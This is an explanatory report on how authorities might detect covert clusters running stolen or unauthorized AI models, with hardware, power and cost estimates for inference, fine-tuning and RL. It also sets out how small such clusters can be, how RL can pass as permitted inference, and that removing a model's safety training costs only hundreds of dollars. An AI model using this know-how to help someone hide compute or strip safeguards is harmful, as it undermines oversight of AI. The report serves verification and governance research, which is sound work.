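# Detecting covert inference and fine-tuning clusters that run unauthorized AI models

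## What is a covert AI cluster, and who would look for one?

A covert AI cluster is a group of AI chips that its operator hides from authorities or treaty partners entitled to know about it. The operator would most likely use it to run or further train an AI model they have no right to use, such as one copied from the company that built it. Creating a leading model occupies a very large data center for months, and a site that size is hard to hide. Running the finished model takes far less hardware, possibly little enough to fit in an ordinary building. Export officials, intelligence services, and the researchers now drafting possible international agreements on AI have a practical interest in whether anyone could find such a deployment.

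### Weights, training and inference

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

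Pretraining is the first and usually most concentrated stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples to change its behavior or skills. It also includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs.

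Someone who obtains a model's weights can run inference or post-training without paying for pretraining. Because the weights are just a file, a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

### How large is a cluster?

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a job's total FLOP measures how much computation it takes, however long it lasts. To compare clusters built from different chips, researchers convert their computing power into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training, but real jobs often reach only about 40 percent of that.

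An H100 chip draws up to 0.7 kW. The rule of thumb is 1 to 1.4 kW per H100 once you include the server's other processors, memory and fans, and the building's cooling. That is roughly the average draw of one American home. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce AI agreements, uses the lower figure and puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at 10 MW.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 30 days at 40% of rated speed | What houses it |
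|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 8–11 kW | about 10²² | part of one rack |
| 100 | 100–140 kW | about 10²³ | a 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 1–1.4 MW | about 10²⁴ | a small or mid-size commercial building |
| 10,000 | 10–14 MW | about 10²⁵ | a building covering some 2,000 square meters |
| 100,000 | 100–140 MW | about 10²⁶ | a very large data center |

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a cluster built from them needs less electricity than the table gives for the same computing power. This makes the cluster harder to find by its electricity use or heat.

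### What makes a model unauthorized?

Whether an operator is authorized to run a model is a legal question, and a chip draws the same power and gives off the same heat either way. An operator can lack authorization because someone stole the weights or exported them in violation of export controls, or because an agreement forbids the model no matter who owns it. As of December 2026, the law covering these cases is very uneven.

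Theft is the clearest case legally. Breaking into a company's computers and copying its trade secrets is a crime in the United States and most other countries, and prosecutors don't need an AI-specific law to charge it. The law is less clear on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, gaining capability without the original weights leaving their owner's servers. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) called it uncertain whether American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibits distillation. Senators had introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act two weeks earlier, but Lohn doubted that it was strong enough to deter model theft.

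As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, the weights of the most capable models of their time. American agencies have publicly alleged distillation instead. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), they warned in September that six China-based firms had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A firm that does this ends up with its own weights, which it can run openly at home, so it needs a covert cluster much less than a thief does.

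The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft of model weights has happened, because an intelligence service capable of one would have every reason to keep quiet about it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a December 4, 2026 *Financial Times* report on how well the two companies protect their weights. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. That level keeps out criminal groups without state backing but cannot reliably stop government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. But according to Faisal, Anthropic said in its own August risk report that its current safeguards do not cover state attackers with novel methods, and that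 no frontier developer meets that bar.

According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the AI Diffusion Rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models. The control covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if their training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). On the scale above, that is 100,000 H100s working for a month. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and a new regulation formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. The text of that regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the old rule "has never been enforced." The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains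 that the rescission also removed the export classification for model weights, so American export law no longer has a standing category for them.

The new regulation controls chips instead. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that supplies a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is a small cluster by industry standards, but it would be a lot of hardware for someone who only wanted to run a stolen model.

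Commerce has also shown that it will act against individual models. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Until then, no export control had covered access to them, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce was newly treating a model itself as a controlled item and remote use of the model as an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress at the time. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest on short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Commerce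 withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but it could again change a model's export status by sending a letter to one company.

The third kind of rule does not exist yet, because no international agreement in force bans a model or requires states to declare their AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that computer scientists are discussing a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, all from researchers and advocates. One of the proposals would monitor clusters with as few as 16 H100s. Much of the literature on hidden clusters is therefore about detecting breaches of agreements that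 have only been proposed.

### Who hides, and who searches?

A state can hide a cluster more easily than anyone else. It can set aside chips from a national stock, put them on military land, withhold the electricity records and close the airspace. If the reported security ratings are right, a state is also the most likely to steal a model. Its motives may be mixed, however. Lohn observes that China blocks American AI services, promotes domestic chips even when this causes shortages, and competes more on how widely its models are used than on having the best one. But he also argues that models with strong hacking skills now give a tactical advantage. And in April 2026 Mythos was closed to outsiders, so a rival service that wanted to know what the model could do would have had to steal it.

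A company, by contrast, already owns or rents chips for lawful business, so its simplest course is to run the unauthorized model among its other jobs. It also has auditors, regulators, and employees who can resign and reveal what they know. A criminal group would probably operate on the smallest scale, using a few servers bought through intermediaries or rented under a false name. Even level 3 security should keep such a group out of a leading developer's systems, so it would most likely get the model from a corrupt insider or from someone more capable who passed along a copy.

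The evidence a searcher can find depends heavily on what it may lawfully or physically reach. An intelligence service can photograph a site from orbit, intercept communications or recruit an informant without anyone's permission, but it cannot walk into a foreign building or ask a foreign utility for a customer's bills. Third parties also have difficulty checking its findings, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts as a drawback of national intelligence.

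No treaty inspectorate exists for AI. If one were created, it would have whatever access its treaty granted. Proposals usually include entry to declared data centers (those a state has reported, along with their chips), interviews with staff, and sometimes short-notice visits to suspected sites.

Depending on national law, a domestic regulator can compel the release of electricity records, customs filings and cloud companies' customer lists, or ask a court for a warrant. Its powers end at the border, and they are of little use if its own government runs the cluster. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that polices chip exports, comes closest to this role. Lohn told the commission that the agency was underfunded while Chinese companies smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. Clusters built from those chips already fit the definition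 of covert, even without a treaty.

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the physical search methods by the permission they require. Satellites need none, aircraft need access to the airspace, and power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. A regulator can read a domestic warehouse's electricity bill, while a foreign intelligence service can see mostly its roof. Searching is therefore easiest for a regulator pursuing a criminal group at home and hardest for an intelligence service pursuing a hostile state. The reported security ratings suggest that weight theft would lead to the harder case.

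### Hidden clusters and hidden workloads

A rule on the use of AI chips can be enforced only on chips that somebody is monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide this into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, making sure that new chips reach monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are elsewhere.

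Monitoring new chips makes it easier to find hidden ones. If every new chip goes into a monitored site, the hidden stock can't grow, so the search for it is a single effort at the start of the agreement. The search has to continue if new chips are diverted elsewhere.

Of the three, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the clusters that matter get smaller. Monitoring works chip by chip, so a small declared site is no harder to watch than a large one, though watching many small sites costs more. Tracking new chips is easier because the supply chain is very narrow. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory that goes with them. A search for hidden capacity has no such advantage, and it gets harder as clusters shrink because more ordinary buildings resemble them.

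Their analysis considers only technical feasibility and only specialized AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. It also assumes a threshold of computing power below which nobody needs to look. Baker and colleagues limit their own scope to thousands of AI chips in use for several months. These limits are sensible for rules on building frontier models, but a stolen model running on a few dozen chips could fall below them.

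Baker and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of undeclared computing. A hidden cluster is a data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that inspectors do not know about. A hidden workload is something an operator runs in a known data center but has not accounted for. In the three-part scheme, the first counts as a failure to find capacity, and the second as a failure to control capacity already found.

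Hidden clusters and hidden workloads call for different evidence. A search for a hidden cluster can look for the building, its power supply and cooling, the purchase of the chips, or the people who work there. These signs don't reveal a hidden workload, because it runs at a known site that is expected to use a lot of electricity. The searcher has to learn what the chips are computing, which takes access to the site's records, its network traffic or the machines themselves. That access doesn't help inspectors find a building they don't know about. A company with a busy cloud business would probably find a hidden workload cheaper and less conspicuous than a secret building. A state that expected inspectors in its declared data centers would have more reason to keep some of its chips elsewhere.

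## How much hardware does it take to run a stolen model?

The minimum hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on memory. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may need only a few dozen to run. The largest open-weight models fit on one to three servers of eight chips each. More chips let the operator run more conversations at once or run them faster.

### Memory sets the minimum

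A model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For every token, the chips fetch weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. If the weights are on a disk or in a computer's ordinary memory, the chips spend most of their time waiting for them. An operator who wants normal speed therefore keeps the whole model in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. An H100 has 80 GB of this memory, so a server of eight has 640 GB. The later H200 has the same arithmetic speed but 141 GB of fast memory.

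The space a model takes up is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with a trillion parameters fills about 2 TB. Quantization shrinks the model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the space, and going to 4 quarters it. Rounding can reduce quality somewhat, but developers can train a model to tolerate it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this for 4-bit weights in its Kimi K3 model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Someone who stole a model without such training might have to choose between a somewhat worse model at 4 bits and twice the memory at 8 bits.

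Most large models today use a design called mixture-of-experts. The developer divides much of the network into blocks, or experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Using fewer parameters per token reduces the arithmetic, but the hardware still needs enough memory for all of them because, as the hosting company Featherless points out, nobody can predict which experts the next token will need.

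A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits needs about 500 GB, which fits in one server of eight H100s with 140 GB to spare. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a real model of this size, with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The fit is tighter in practice because some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision. A 4-bit version of its successor, Kimi K2.5, takes up 591 GB according to the title of the forum thread *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, which leaves only 49 GB of the server free.

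The free memory matters because each conversation needs its own share. A model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the conversation. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts it at 70 KB per token for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. At that rate, a session of 100,000 tokens, which is ordinary for a long programming task, would take 7 GB. The H100 server, with 49 GB free, could hold at most seven such sessions. A server with eight H200s would have about 540 GB free, enough for more than seventy.

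At 4 bits, the weights of a five-trillion-parameter model take 2.5 TB, which in theory just fits in the 2.56 TB of memory on four H100 servers. If the file exceeded its calculated size by the same proportion as the Kimi file, it would take nearly 3 TB, and the operator would need a fifth server. The last two columns below include that overhead and round up to whole servers.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | H100s needed at 4 bits | Power |
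|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB | 8 | 8–11 kW |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 24 | 24–34 kW |
| 5 trillion | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2.5 TB | 40 | 40–56 kW |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading closed models, so outsiders don't know which row applies to the models most worth stealing. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3 but doesn't show how it reached that estimate. Even if the models were twice as large as estimated, their weights would fit on about 48 H100s.

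Models have grown quickly, but so has the memory on each chip. Quilici and colleagues note that Kimi K3 is too big for one server of Nvidia's B200 chips. A server of the newer B300s has about 2.3 TB of memory and can hold it. The minimum hardware for running published models has therefore stayed at about one server of the latest chips.

An operator who will accept a slow model can use even less hardware. Posters in the Nvidia thread estimated that eight of the company's Spark desktop computers would run the trillion-parameter Kimi at perhaps 60 tokens per second with short inputs. In a Hacker News discussion, one reader quoted an estimate of about 10 tokens per second on a single 24 GB graphics card with 256 GB of ordinary memory. That setup compresses the weights to under 2 bits each, which probably degrades the model. These are hobbyists' estimates, not measurements, but they cover the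 kind of consumer hardware that Koopmanschap and Barten left out of their analysis.

### How many conversations can a server handle?

A chip generating text for one user spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory. It can apply the loaded weights to many conversations in little extra time, so operators process users in batches. Larger batches raise the server's total output but slow the text each user receives. A figure for total tokens per second is therefore hard to interpret without the speed per user.

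SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — H200 vs MI355X* reports measurements for a trillion-parameter Kimi model running at 4 bits. Each H200 processes 949 tokens per second while each user receives 32 per second, several times a comfortable reading speed. The total includes the users' inputs, which are eight times as long as the answers, so an eight-chip server would write about 850 tokens per second, enough for about 27 users at once. At 63 tokens per second each, it could serve about ten. The same page's figures for output per megawatt imply about 1.4 kW of power per chip, or 11 kW for the server.

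A model can run much more slowly on chips with less memory. DeepSeek R1, which has the same 671 billion parameters as V3, takes up 671 GB at 8 bits, slightly more than one H100 server can hold. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 at the same user speed. The two chips do arithmetic equally fast, so memory probably explains much of the gap, though the software also differed.

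Good software and a larger cluster can greatly increase output. In May 2025 the team behind SGLang, a free program for running models, spread DeepSeek over 96 H100s, with some servers reading inputs and others writing answers. Each writing server produced 22,300 tokens per second, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). That is about 26 times the Kimi figure, on older chips. However, the prompts were only 2,000 tokens long, and the 22,300 figure doesn't measure the speed each user would get.

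Quilici and colleagues report that agents now dominate commercial traffic, which used to be mostly chat. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It reasons, calls a tool such as a code editor, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Its conversations get long, so the key-value cache fills the memory.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can run at a target speed. It replays recorded programming sessions, with inputs averaging 27,000 tokens and reaching 131,000, and adds agents until the system falls below the target. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. With a target of 30 tokens per second, NVIDIA reports 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300, a newer chip sold in racks of 72.

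Some of that forty-fold difference between one generation of chips and the next is an artifact of how the systems were set up. Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself, whereas Artificial Analysis put together the H200 setup and warned that it might have more room for improvement. Some of the difference is also physical, because the weights take up a fixed amount of memory and any extra goes entirely to conversations. Quilici and colleagues saw this with two otherwise similar servers running the same DeepSeek model. The B300 server had 50 percent more memory than the B200 server and held about twice as many tokens of cache, 43 million against 22 million. The B300 server ran 384 coding sessions at once, though not at a guaranteed speed.

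A count in H100-equivalents measures arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how many agents a cluster can run. A GB300 does roughly two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100 but can run dozens of times as many agents. The count also understates the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China with most of the arithmetic removed and the fast memory left in. Each H20 rates at about 0.15 H100-equivalents, so two servers with sixteen of them between them count as fewer than three H100s. *Think Before You Grid-Search* analyzes such a pair serving a 671-billion-parameter model to 64 users at once, and finds that memory traffic, not arithmetic, limits how fast the model generates text. To estimate what a hidden cluster can do with a finished model, investigators also need to know its memory and chip type.

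A thief may also get much less out of the hardware than these benchmarks suggest. Engineers spent months tuning free software for the DeepSeek and Kimi models, and nobody outside the owner has done so for a closed model. Such tuning matters a lot. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that the H100 and H200 generation struggles to run Kimi K3, more because no one has written the specialized code than because of the hardware. A thief with only the weights would have to work out the model's architecture and then write such code, though stealing the owner's serving software as well would avoid most of that work.

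### One server, 100 chips and 1,000 chips

The table scales up the H200 measurements in proportion to the number of chips. The rent is calculated at $2.05 per chip-hour, the retail rate SemiAnalysis lists.

| H200 chips | Power | Rent per month | Chat users at once (1-trillion-parameter Kimi) | Coding agents at once (1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kW | $12,000 | 27 | 11 |
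| 100 | 140 kW | $150,000 | 340 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | $1.5 million | 3,400 | 1,400 |

These figures are optimistic for a model as large as Mythos may be. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports that each AMD MI355X chip handled 1,622 tokens per second when running K3 for agent work. SemiAnalysis measured 17,397 on the same chip for GLM 5.3, a Chinese model about a quarter of K3's size, even though GLM generated text faster for each user. Most of those tokens are old input retrieved from the cache, so neither figure measures how much new text the chip generated. The gap still suggests that a very large model could support far fewer agents than the table shows. The figures may also be based on sessions that are too short. In the programming sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded, the median input was 88,000 tokens, about three times the average in the Artificial Analysis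 test.

**One server** is enough for a small group with a specific purpose. Eleven agents working around the clock could search a target's software for weaknesses, write attack code or go through stolen documents. The group could also test what the model can do, or collect its answers, about 70 million tokens a day at the Kimi rate, to train another model. A criminal group could afford the rent. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of fictional scenarios about a Chinese model with strong hacking skills, similarly assumes that terrorists and crime syndicates could get enough racks to run its imagined model, which has well over a trillion parameters and is too big for a hobbyist's Mac Mini.

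**With 100 chips**, the holder could run 140 agents, perhaps enough for a hacking unit to work on many targets at once or for a laboratory to hand off much of its programming. An agency with a few thousand employees could probably give every employee a chatbot, since only a fraction would use it at any moment. The chips would also have more than enough memory for a five-trillion-parameter model, which would not fit on a single H200 server.

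**With 1,000 chips**, the holder could supply a large government department or a sizable research program. For chat, this capacity is closer to that of a commercial service than one might expect. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reproduces DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025. Its public service, which already had millions of users, ran the V3 and R1 models on at most 278 servers, or 2,224 chips, and generated 168 billion tokens that day. A thousand H200s running at the measured Kimi rate would generate about 9 billion tokens a day, a twentieth as much. At DeepSeek's output per chip, the same number of chips would generate more than half of DeepSeek's total.

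The comparison changes when customers run agents. Suppose a service has five million customers and 2 percent of them have an agent running at any moment. Those 100,000 agents would need about 71,000 H200s at the benchmark rate, so a cluster of 1,000 could support just over 1 percent of them. On GB300s, the whole service would need only about 1,700 chips. Each GB300 draws more power than an H200, roughly 2 kW including the rest of the rack and cooling, so the total would be around 3.5 MW. A covert cluster built from the newest chips might therefore run as many agents as a mid-size commercial service, though a holder with no paying customers would have little reason to want that many for chat or office work.

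### Does long reasoning require a large cluster after all?

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. Lennart Heim, then an information scientist at RAND, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that this makes the number of chips matter more after training. If a model used to answer in one second and now takes ten, each answer ties up the chips for ten times as long. Heim also observed that a developer with ten times the computing power of a rival has, in effect, ten times as many AI "employees." On this view, a thief who steals the weights gets only part of the model's value, because the owner can run many more copies.

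The arithmetic supports Heim's claim about volume. At 30 tokens per second, an agent needs about nine hours to write a million tokens of reasoning. One H200 server running eleven agents could finish nearly thirty such tasks a day, or about three if each task needed ten times as much reasoning. The minimum hardware hardly changes, because the weights take up the same space however long the reasoning is. Longer reasoning does fill more of the key-value cache, so fewer agents fit on the server. The benchmark already reflects some of this effect, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* specifies that every model runs at its highest reasoning setting.

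Small clusters fall furthest behind when the operator needs many attempts at one problem. Suppose a hard problem takes a thousand attempts of a million tokens each, and the operator keeps the best one. A single server would need about five weeks, and 100 chips would need about three days. With 1,000 chips, all the attempts could run at once and finish in about nine hours. A month's delay might not matter to a group looking for a flaw in software that will still be in use next year, but it would matter a great deal to a state trying to keep up with a rival's AI research, where each result feeds into the next experiment.

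Heim's argument holds up well for competition between countries, which Heim was discussing, but it is a weaker reason to ignore small deployments. Heim also expects the computing needed for any given task to keep falling, and gives the example of a job that drops from 500 chip-hours to 100. Newer chips also reduce the amount of hardware needed. Inspectors can concentrate on clusters of thousands of chips if the aim is to stop a rival state from running a stolen model across its economy. But if they are trying to keep a model with dangerous hacking skills away from everyone without permission to run it, even one unauthorized server is a failure.

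## How much compute does it take to fine-tune or further train a stolen model?

Someone with enough hardware to run a stolen model can usually fine-tune it within days on the same machines or about twice as many. Reinforcement learning takes longer. Published runs range from three days on half a server for a small model to twelve days on 512 chips for a large one.

The standard estimate for any kind of training is

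FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens.

For each training token, the chips do about six operations per active parameter, two to compute the model's output (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how each weight should change. Suppose the model has 50 billion active parameters, about as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the thief wants to train it on a billion tokens, roughly the length of 7,500 books. The job takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An H100 has a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35 percent of that speed it does about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the job takes ten H100-days, or 30 hours on one server of eight chips.

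Thirty-five percent utilization is a good result. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and fine-tuning on the H800, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. At 15 percent, the job takes 23 days on one chip. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a rental price of $2.49 per H100-hour in April 2026, so the job is still cheap, at about $600 for 35 percent utilization and $1,400 for 15 percent.

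### Memory is the harder constraint

The formula counts only active parameters, but the hardware has to hold all of them, and training needs far more memory per parameter than inference. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the suggested change), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that steady the updates. That totals 16 bytes, compared with half a byte to run the model at 4 bits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a group of 50 chips with 80 GB each training a 250-billion-parameter model, which also works out to 16 bytes per parameter.

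A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 TB of GPU memory, or 200 H100s, even if they could process the training data in an hour or two. This is an obstacle for a thief with one or two servers.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use. The trainer freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, added beside each large one. A weight matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 64 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 (a setting for its width) has 2 × 8,000 × 16 = 256,000, or 0.4 percent as many. The gradients and running averages shrink in the same proportion, and the frozen weights can be stored at 8 bits or fewer each. LoRA also cuts the arithmetic by up to a third, because the chips no longer compute changes to the frozen weights.

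| Parameters | Full fine-tuning | H100s | LoRA with weights at 8 bits | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 200 | 1.1 TB | 16 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 45 TB | 560 | 3 TB | 40 |
| 5 trillion | 80 TB | 1,000 | 5.3 TB | 72 |

The table rounds up to whole servers but leaves out the intermediate results that training also has to store, so the real minimum is somewhat higher. The hardware listed for LoRA is only about twice what is needed to run the same models at 4 bits. Newer chips reduce the server counts in both columns. Seven B300 servers (56 chips) have the 16 TB of memory needed for full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model.

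Adapters have limited capacity, so they suit a change in behavior or a narrow skill better than a large body of new knowledge. A thief who wants to add that much knowledge may still want full fine-tuning. For small models, the choice of method hardly affects the hardware needed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for teaching models to recognize unsafe prompts. Each run fit on a single rented RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the whole study cost $88.60.

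### Removing a model's safety training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights can undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a cost in the hundreds of dollars for a model with 70 billion parameters, and Hadley also gives a figure in the hundreds in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The cost was apparently not much higher for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a secondhand account of an April 2026 evaluation. Hadley adds that undoing the training can make a model measurably worse and is harder for larger models.

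Five hundred dollars pays for about 200 H100-hours, or one server for a day. A search for buildings or their power use is unlikely to catch a job that short. If investigators find the cluster at all, they will probably find it during the months of inference that follow. They should also assume that a stolen model no longer refuses any request.

### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like inference

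In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks, such as solving a math problem or repairing a program, and is trained on the scored attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, describes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt.

Writing an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes six. If the trainer used every attempt, writing would account for only a quarter of the arithmetic. It would still take most of the time, because chips generating text are often idle while they wait for data from memory. If the chips ran at 5 percent of their top speed when writing and 35 percent when training, writing would take 70 percent of the time. Trainers also discard many attempts, for instance when the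 model solves a problem every time and so has nothing to learn from it. If they keep one attempt in ten, writing is 77 percent of the arithmetic and an even larger share of the time.

To a searcher, the servers that write attempts during reinforcement learning (RL) look like servers answering customers, and they need little contact with one another. In pretraining, the chips exchange gradients for the whole model at every step, which can mean more than a terabyte for a model of DeepSeek's size, so developers buy expensive high-speed networks. In RL, even a very long attempt is only a fraction of a megabyte of text. The largest transfer is the updated weights, which the writing servers need from time to time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore treats most RL as inference that can continue when communication between servers is restricted. This means the absence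 of a high-speed network is weak evidence that a cluster is only running a model. Because RL needs less communication than pretraining, it is also easier to spread over several sites or pass off as permitted inference, as later sections discuss.

### What published RL runs have used

DeepSeek gave unusually full figures for R1. It used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through RL, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating the training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million H800-hours for the full training of V3, the model R1 was built on, so turning V3 into a leading reasoning model took only about 5 percent as much compute as training V3. The $294,000 excludes V3's training and DeepSeek's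 earlier trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model.

University groups and small companies have since published much smaller runs.

| Run | Model size | Chips | Chip-hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 512 H800 | 147,000 | 12 days |
| *Glasseek* (2026), RL stage | 9 billion | 32, type not stated | 1,536 | 2 days |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) | small open model | 8 A100 | 750 | 4 days |
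| *Context-Aware RL* (2026) | 7–8 billion | 4 H200 | 240–288 | 2.5–3 days |

*Glasseek* (2026) trained a model to do multi-step searches. The RL stage took more than six times as many chip-hours as the fine-tuning before it. If chip-hours rise in proportion to active parameters, the same training on a model with 50 billion active parameters would take about 8,500 chip-hours, or three and a half days on 100 chips. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) did each training run on half a server.

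Good scoring can greatly reduce the hardware needed for training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a research agent for about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for the earlier DR Tulu project. Its more detailed scoring let the model learn in 140 training steps instead of 1,900. An investigator who estimates a hidden program's ability from its chips alone could therefore be off by a factor of ten or more.

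### A training run of 10²³ FLOP

Rahman describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement that would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP and require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A 10²³ FLOP run is a useful benchmark for serious post-training. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, that is enough compute to train on about 330 billion tokens, more than 300 times the fine-tuning job worked out above. With H100s running at 35 percent of their top speed, the run takes about 3,300 H100-days, or 33 days on 100 chips, and costs about $200,000 in rental fees.

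RL takes longer for the same number of operations. Denain and Wu put its hardware utilization at 5 to 20 percent, though their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The table uses the higher range.

| H100s | Fine-tuning, at 35% | RL, at 20% | RL, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| 100 | 33 days | 59 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 6 days | 23 days |

At these rates, R1's 147,000 chip-hours amount to between 3 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek could therefore have trained R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025, from V3 without clearly exceeding the proposed limit. A cluster just small enough to avoid registration could reach the limit with seven months of fine-tuning or at least a year of RL.

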